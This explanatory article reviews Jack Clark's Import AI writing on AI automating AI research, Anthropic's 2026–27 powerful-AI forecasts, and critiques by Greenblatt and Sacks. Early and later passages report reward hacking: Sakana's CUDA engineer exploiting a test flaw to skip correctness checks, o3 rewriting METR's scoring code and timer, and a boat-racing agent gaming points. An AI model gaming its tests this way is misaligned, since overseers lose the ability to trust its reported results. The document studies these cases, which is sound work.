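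The engineers had shown that R1 writes better kernels when it has more test-time compute. Their work did not change R1, and someone would still have to use the kernel to train a better model. Clark acknowledged in the item that no AI system could yet develop its own successor. He had applied the idea in a similarly loose way a week earlier, when he called the release of SYNTHETIC-1 "recursive development".

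In *Import AI 401* (2025), Clark described the AI CUDA Engineer, software from the Japanese company Sakana AI that translated ordinary AI code into CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its chips. The software tried many variations, kept the fastest and combined them. Sakana reported speedups of 10 to 100 times. Then a Twitter user found that some of the CUDA programs it produced exploited a memory flaw in the test and skipped the check for correct answers. Outsiders could not confirm the speedups. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes a statement in which Sakana admitted the problem.

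Clark reported the cheating alongside the results, and he discussed the subject again in June in *Import AI 415* (2025). METR had caught o3 rewriting the scoring code and overwriting the timer that measured its speed. Clark suspected that this was a symptom of models becoming aware of their situation, though he admitted it was not proof. METR's simpler explanation was that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns a high score. Under either explanation, automated research needs tests that the system cannot fool.

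In the February item Clark also predicted that AI-driven optimisation would produce at least one widely used CUDA kernel by the end of 2025. In May Google DeepMind (2025) announced that AlphaEvolve, its system for evolving programs with a language model, had made an important kernel in Gemini 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. That kernel ran on Google's own chips, so it isn't CUDA and doesn't strictly confirm the forecast, but it confirms the idea behind it much better than the Nvidia and Sakana examples do, because Google used the result to train a model.

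The 23% kernel speedup cut total training time by only 1%, so the kernel must have taken up about a twentieth of the original training time. Even making it infinitely fast would save no more than that.

In June, Clark covered a Stanford group that had meant only to generate training data and was surprised to find that some of the resulting kernels matched or beat those written by experts. The group had a model propose ideas in plain English, wrote several versions of each, and developed the fastest further. Clark was struck by how easy this was and wrote that AI was starting to speed up parts of AI research. The results were preliminary, and the group measured how fast the kernels ran but did not measure any effect on the pace of research.

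### A software explosion, or co-improvement

In *Import AI 406* (31 March 2025), Clark covered a paper by the research organisation Forethought on what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Forethought's researchers estimate that AI software becomes twice as efficient about every six months.

Once AI does the research, progress could speed up or slow down, depending on whether feedback outweighs diminishing returns. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever research effort doubles. Doubling efficiency also doubles the effort, because the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Each doubling therefore comes sooner than the last if $r$ is above 1, while progress slows if $r$ is below 1, as good ideas become harder to find. The Forethought researchers thought that $r$ could be above 1, and that software efficiency might then double every few days.

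Clark's headline changed their "could" to "seems likely". His own reasons were that AI research moves fast because it happens in software, that researchers can run many kinds of experiment in parallel, that people can delegate tasks to agents, and that METR had shown the tasks getting longer. These are good reasons to think AI can do much of the work, but they don't show whether $r$ is above 1, which an explosion requires. Experiments also need chips, and a million automated researchers would have to share them. Clark sensibly qualified his claim by saying he expected automation mainly within the kinds of AI research people already do.

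In December he reported on a position paper, *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*. In it, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, argued that companies should build AI that is good at working with human researchers, from choosing problems to running experiments. They predicted that this collaboration would lead to big new ideas sooner than AI working alone would, and that it would be safer and easier to steer.

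Clark answered in *Import AI 437* (2025) with a line from the television series *The Wire*: "You want it to be one way, but it's the other way". He thought the goal sensible but suspected that the Meta researchers were describing a world unlikely to exist. He offered no evidence against the proposal in that item. The disagreement is about whether people will remain useful enough to be worth waiting for. His reading of Woolf's coding experiment in January, that human help matters mostly at the start, is consistent with his doubt. But companies, including his own, will partly decide how much human involvement to keep, so it is odd to treat the outcome as if they had no control over it.

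The same issue describes a loop without people. DeepMind's SIMA 2, a game-playing agent, struggled with the crafting menu in a Viking survival game it had not trained on. A Gemini model set it tasks and scored its attempts, and DeepMind trained the agent on the successful ones. It eventually built a shelter within an hour. Unlike R1 in Nvidia's loop, SIMA 2 itself changed, but it learned only how to play one game.

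### The stages in the October speech

In a speech at a conference in Berkeley, which he printed in October in *Import AI 431* (2025), Clark divided AI's help with AI development into stages a couple of years apart. AI was useless for this at first, then became AI that "marginally speeds up coders", and by 2025 was "AI that improves bits of the next AI, with increasing autonomy and agency". He said, without giving figures, that coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were already speeding up developers at the labs and writing substantial pieces of the code used to train later models.

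Clark's first stage is too harsh unless he meant only language models. Google had used an AI system called AlphaChip to lay out parts of its AI chips since about 2020, and Clark had cited it in February as an example of AI improving AI. The second stage is too general, since the experienced developers in METR's study were still losing time in early 2025 when they used AI tools. AlphaEvolve is good public evidence for the third stage.

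Evidence from 2026 suggests that the third stage advanced quickly. In *Import AI 448* (2026), Clark quoted the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who by March found her 14 January predictions about software engineering "much too conservative". The issue also covers an agent from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, that writes CUDA code. bayesiansapien summarises benchmark results that Clark gathered in May. On a benchmark that tests whether models can reproduce the findings of published papers, the best score rose from 21.5% in September 2024 to 95.5% in December 2025. On a set of machine learning competitions, it rose from 16.9% to 64.4%.

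These tasks are parts of a researcher's job, and each has a known answer or a score. Outsiders have a harder time observing how much sooner a lab finishes its next model with AI's help. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in May that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI speeding up its own research and development. Anthropic is well placed to know, but it also has a commercial interest in AI appearing capable.

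In *Import AI 455* (2026), Clark considered it likely that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor with no human involved, though he did not think any system could do so yet.

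## Clark's forecasts of powerful AI and the criticism of them

By the time Clark put a date on AI building its own successor, he and Anthropic had been making a broader forecast for more than a year. It was about what Anthropic calls powerful AI. In a submission to the White House dated 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) gave such systems four properties:

1. Their intellectual abilities match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering.
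2. They can use every interface available to a person doing digital work, including text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet.
3. They can reason through complex tasks for hours, days or even weeks, asking for clarification when they need it.
4. They can control laboratory equipment, robots and manufacturing tools through digital connections.

The company's shorthand for this is "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".

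### From "could" to "we expect"

In the submission, Anthropic wrote that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing it, Anthropic made a much stronger claim that excluded most of 2027: "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic attributed this view to Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, but Amodei wrote there only that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 and might take much longer. In the submission, Anthropic also wrote, without hedging, that "Powerful AI technology will be built during this Administration", which means by January 2029.

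Clark gave the narrower window in his *Politico* interview the same month, in a passage Willison quotes. He promised that he and Anthropic would be "more forthright" in 2025 about how fast AI was arriving, and said "we have this notion" that systems with Nobel-level abilities will be built in late 2026 or early 2027. "Notion" is a weaker word than "expectation", but he was clearly speaking for the company.

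Clark was more careful when he wrote for himself. In the essay that opens issue 405, on 24 March, he said he wanted to be more forthright "as an individual". He thought powerful AI would arrive soon, "likely during this Presidential Administration", which ends in January 2029, and was increasingly worried that it would "perhaps" come towards the end of 2026 or in 2027. Two weeks later, he compared this earlier date with Google DeepMind's view that very powerful systems could arrive by 2030. He attributed the earlier date to Anthropic and again used "could".

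Also in April, Clark recommended *AI 2027*, a detailed fictional account of how AI might become superhuman within a few years. He called it "very, very good" and added that "likely much of it will come true", though he didn't say which parts. He was most bothered that governments hardly figure in the story until late, while companies decide the future of the species.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, collected many of these statements in November 2025, in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He notes that Clark confirmed in September that Anthropic still held something like the original forecast. Greenblatt could not tell whether the company meant odds above 50% or only a substantial chance, because its wording kept changing, so he settled on about 50%.

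Amodei had also forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest, and might be writing essentially all of it by March 2026. Greenblatt thinks the 90% forecast was wrong, though he admits that this depends on what one counts. He also thinks the share of code written by AI is a poor measure, because Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them only 20 to 40% faster even though it was probably writing most of their code.

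### Slow growth with fast AI

Four days after the March essay, Clark recorded his interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler. He gave a low estimate of 3% and a high estimate of 5% for the US economy's annual growth rate in ten years' time. Cowen, who put the current average at 2.2%, said he often heard forecasts of 20 or 30%, which he considered absurd.

Clark expected AI to create a part of the economy that starts small and grows very fast, while large sectors such as healthcare adopt it slowly. He was also sceptical about AI in the physical world. Developers of self-driving cars had made promising early progress and then spent years on thousands of small problems. He had just read a paper in which the best robot hand succeeded 60% of the time, and said he would not buy a robot butler with that success rate at holding his baby.

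These views are barely compatible with powerful AI in 2027. By 2035 the country of geniuses would have been at work for about eight years, and his low estimate would mean that millions of AIs as capable as Nobel laureates had added less than one percentage point to annual growth. His high estimate of 5% would still be a big change, since an economy doubles in 14 years at that rate, compared with 32 years at 2.2%. His doubts about robots are also hard to reconcile with the fourth property in Anthropic's definition. However, Clark said he had consistently underestimated AI and might be doing so again.

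### What to do if the dates are right

The March essay is mainly about policy. Clark listed what he had advocated so far: outside testing of AI systems, better economic monitoring, investment in chips and electricity, and better security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions because they help whether powerful AI arrives in 2027 or 2040. If it arrives in 2027, he wrote, they are "almost certainly not" enough.

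The stronger measures would have serious drawbacks if the forecast were wrong. Extreme security would make life miserable for a lab's staff and slow their work, and the lab might later abandon the security measures. Mandatory testing by third parties before release would add delay and could provoke a backlash. Loud warnings about a particular misuse could get policymakers' attention, but if the misuse never happened, policymakers would be less likely to listen the next time. The warnings might also give someone the idea of trying it.

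Clark did not put numbers on this, but the choice has a simple form. Let $p$ be the chance that powerful AI arrives soon, $B$ the benefit of a measure if it does, and $C$ the cost if it doesn't. The measure is worth taking when

$$pB > (1-p)\,C.$$

At even odds, the benefit only has to exceed the cost, but if $p$ is 6%, the benefit has to be about 16 times the cost. The difference between "could" and "we expect" can therefore determine whether mandatory testing is sensible or reckless.

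Some readers objected that a company that expected powerful AI within two years should already be asking for the stronger measures. Clark counted slower progress as a drawback, but it is arguably a benefit if the progress is dangerous. Mikhail Samin goes further in *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, accusing Anthropic of lobbying against regulation and mostly failing to support SB 1047, a California bill, vetoed by the governor in 2024, on the safety of the largest AI models. He says Clark talks about the dangers in public, but Anthropic's lobbyists sound much like OpenAI's in private. For evidence, he tells readers to ask the officials.

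The objection is a good one, but the essay is not a case against regulation. Clark had written that his existing proposals were too weak, and he was asking whether to support more drastic ones. Anthropic had also partly supported such measures. It told the White House in its submission that developers "should be required" to test their systems if there was evidence of critical national security risks, but that the government first needed the expertise to judge that evidence. It also warned that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had become more capable of helping with aspects of biological weapons development, and this warning is close to the third of Clark's more drastic options.

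Anthropic later went further. In June 2026 Amodei wrote that it was time to go beyond transparency to "more serious and binding regulation of AI". The same month, *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company was urging a global pause in development. These calls support reading the March essay as a step towards stronger measures, but Anthropic moved slowly given that it had expected powerful AI by early 2027.

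Clark described one reason for the delay in issue 410, in an essay called "Eschatological AI Policy Is Very Difficult". Eschatology is the study of the end of the world. He imagines a senior official already dealing with a war in Europe, a trade crisis and seventeen groups planning attacks. Then a young person with a PhD says that "something akin to god" is coming in two years and that everyone may die. Every response creates a problem for the official. Export controls anger an industry, a new institute takes staff from other work, and companies negotiating voluntary commitments have more people and better information than the government. If a policy works, it prevents a disaster that few people believed in. Clark offered no solution, but his account helps explain why he took his case to the public in October.

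### The October speech and the charge of fear-mongering

On 13 October Clark printed "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", the Berkeley speech in which he set out the stages of AI's help with AI development. He compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark says that when we turn on the light, we find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

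Clark bases the metaphor on an argument that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the conditions, add data and computing power, and get something too complex for anyone to have planned. Clark has watched this work for a decade and sees no technical barrier ahead, but he says developers still can't specify exactly what they want. His example is a boat-racing game from his time at OpenAI, in which an AI system learned to circle through the same targets, crashing and catching fire, because this scored more points than finishing the race. He thinks a language model trained to be helpful presents the same problem.

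He adds that newer models show more situational awareness, meaning they sometimes behave as though they know they are AI systems. Anthropic had reported a jump in this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, released the month before. Clark also thinks AI may one day have its own preferences about the design of its successors.

His proposal is much milder than his imagery. He wants AI companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the public. He says people worried about jobs should "force us to share economic data", and those worried about children's safety or misaligned AI should force companies to publish what they know about these problems. Anthropic later acted on the demand for economic data. Axios reported in May 2026 that the company would publish monthly reports on how AI was changing work.

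On 14 October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, responded to Clark's post about the speech. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as accusing Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to adopt rules that favour one's own company. Sacks also called it "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting startups.

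Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (2025), Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti, disputed the idea that safety talk is just a commercial tactic, calling it a "convenient line" for people who want AI to develop faster. In *AI #138 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the speech "sincere, excellent" and told his readers to read all of it.

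Sacks had a point about the states. Amodei has since written that Anthropic helped pass SB 53, California's AI transparency law, in 2025, and supported similar laws in New York and Illinois. But the speech is weak evidence of a plot to frighten people into accepting regulation. Clark asked the public to force disclosures on his own company, and in March he had emphasized the cost of mandatory testing, which someone trying to scare people into accepting it would be unlikely to do. Even if Clark was sincere, Anthropic could still benefit from the rules it supports. Clark was also quick to question other people's motives. He said that some people, whom he did not name, were spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI is only a tool.

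By May 2026, the administration was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before release. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* points out that administration officials had once mocked the idea. But in August, after leaving his job, Sacks was still accusing Amodei of regulatory capture, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026).

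### Greenblatt's test

Greenblatt took the forecast more seriously than Sacks did and thought it was probably wrong. He first worked out what powerful AI would have to be able to do:

- carry out AI research and development with essentially no human help, at least about as fast as people do it now;
- do nearly all the remote work of a company or laboratory in most scientific fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

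He would consider the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could not do these things by the start of July 2027. The first is the easiest to judge, at least for people inside AI companies. The systems would not have to be publicly available.

Anthropic had given almost no intermediate forecasts, so Greenblatt wrote some for it. He compressed the schedule in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length and worked back from powerful AI in March 2027. The tasks below are engineering jobs inside an AI company, measured by how long they take a capable engineer who is new to them.

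| Date | Research engineers work faster by | What AI usually completes |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | tasks of about 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | tasks of a day |
| June 2026 | almost 3 times | tasks of two weeks |
| September 2026 | about 5 times | tasks of many months |
| December 2026 | not applicable | all research engineering |
| February 2027 | not applicable | all AI research and development |

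Going from 1.5 hours to two working weeks in eight months takes nearly six doublings, or one about every six weeks, compared with one every seven months in METR's long-run trend. Greenblatt himself expected AI in December 2026 to be roughly at the level the table gives for March 2026, and he put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at around 6%.

He had reasons besides the trend. Some skills might be hard to automate, so AI could do almost everything in engineering well before it could do everything. Engineers working ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, since progress also depends on other things. Powerful AI could also come one to four years after engineering is automated. The counterargument he liked best was that AI agents could barely write software 18 months earlier, so any trend based on their record is short. He gave that some weight but still thought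 a year was too little time.

Progress in early 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. He had read METR's trend as pointing to a time horizon of 16 hours by the end of the year, but METR's early result for Claude Mythos Preview reached at least that by May. He guessed that horizons on real company tasks were about half as long as METR's, so 16 hours would mean a full working day on those tasks. On that basis, the March row of his table came true only slightly late, and about seven months before he expected it. No one can say with confidence whether the June row came true, because it would need a METR horizon of about 160 hours, far beyond what METR can measure reliably.

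Clark had made one of the intermediate forecasts that Greenblatt wanted, though he spoke only for himself. In April 2025 he predicted that AI would beat people on PaperBench by the first quarter of 2026, with a score above 45%. PaperBench is OpenAI's test of whether an agent can reproduce AI papers from scratch. At the time, the best agent scored 21.0%, while researchers with PhDs scored 41.4% on a smaller set of papers after 48 hours of work. Clark later cited a score of 95.5% for reproducing papers, but it came from an easier test in which the agent starts with the paper's own code, so it does not show whether his forecast was right.

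### The definition against the evidence

The forecast period has not ended as of December 2026. How close AI has come depends on which definition is used, because Amodei's essay defined powerful AI more strictly than the submission did. His definition required skill "exceeding that of the most capable humans in the world" at everything a person can do through a computer, and enough computing power to run millions of copies.

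**Nobel-level intellect** is an odd yardstick, since there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, computer science or engineering. AI has passed any reasonable version of it in mathematics. The startup Physical Superintelligence used AI to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Clark wrote in *Import AI 480* that it was rapidly becoming "unremarkable" for computers to extend human knowledge. In computer security, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems, browsers and other software.

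Other sciences are harder to judge. In one study of simulated physics experiments, covered in a late 2026 issue of Import AI, researchers left some real physics out of the simulator. Only GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 coped reliably at their default settings, which took careful work, but work that could also be expected of a good graduate student. In biology, o3 scored 43.8% on a test of practical virology in early 2025, while expert virologists scored 22.1% on questions from their own specialities. The test covers known laboratory problems, not the kind of discovery that wins a Nobel Prize. Clark predicted in May 2026 that people and AI working together would make a Nobel-worthy breakthrough within a year, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic co-founder says AI-enabled breakthrough worthy of a Nobel Prize possible* (2026), but powerful AI should be able to make one without people.

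**Digital interfaces.** Agents could already operate a desktop in 2025, though clumsily. The submission mentions only the ability to do this, so agents meet its standard. Amodei's standard is superhuman skill with every interface, and a few strong results in programming and security don't show that agents meet it.

The forecast that AI would handle long tasks has come true for some kinds of work. The Quantum Insider reported that Physical Superintelligence's system found its proof on the third day of a run. There is less evidence outside mathematics and programming, especially for jobs where the agent has to work out what its employer wants.

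**The physical world.** Sending commands to a laboratory machine is easy for models that write software, but doing useful physical work reliably is much harder. In May 2026 Clark expected two-legged robots to be assisting workers within two years, which would be well after the forecast period ends.

Read loosely, the forecast has nearly come true ahead of schedule. No public system meets Amodei's description or Greenblatt's, though a lab might have a better system that it hasn't released.

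### A different forecast in May 2026

On 4 May 2026 Clark gave his first clear odds, though for automated AI research rather than powerful AI. He put the chance that a frontier model could train its own successor with no human involved by the end of 2028 at about 60%. He did not expect it in 2026. "If you had to push me for a 2027 probability, I'd say 30%", he wrote. The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* gives this as 30% "by 2027", which could be read as before 2027 begins, but Clark meant by the end of that year. His numbers imply that if it hasn't happened by then, it has a 30 in 70 chance, or about 43%, of happening during 2028.

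This is narrower than powerful AI, because a system could build its successor without knowing any biology or controlling a robot. Clark doesn't think it would need to be a genius either. In his view, AI mostly advances when people make something bigger, see what breaks and fix it, and AI is already good at that kind of work. On one Anthropic test of making a small training program run faster, Claude's average speedup rose from 2.9 times in May 2025 to 52 times in April 2026. A person needs four to eight hours to reach a speedup of 4 times. Agents were weaker at training a small model to do well on various tests. The models they trained scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions trained by people.

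The two forecasts are hard to reconcile if Greenblatt is right that powerful AI means AI that can do all of AI research. Powerful AI would then be no more likely by mid-2027 than automated AI research. Clark gave automated AI research only a 30% chance by the end of that year, which is much lower than "we expect" suggests. Either he had become less confident than Anthropic was on its web page, or he never thought that powerful AI had to do all of AI research on its own.

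Clark did not give a higher number for 2027 because he thought research needs some creativity, and AI had shown little of it. A Gemini model given about 700 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős had produced 13 solutions, and the mathematicians involved found only one of them interesting. That reason is much weaker after the proofs of late 2026, although proving someone else's conjecture is not the same as deciding what to study. Clark also wrote that if automation hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, that will reveal a "fundamental deficiency" in current methods. That goes too far, because frontier models are very expensive to train, as he pointed out himself, and a lab might be unwilling to hand a whole training run over to AI.
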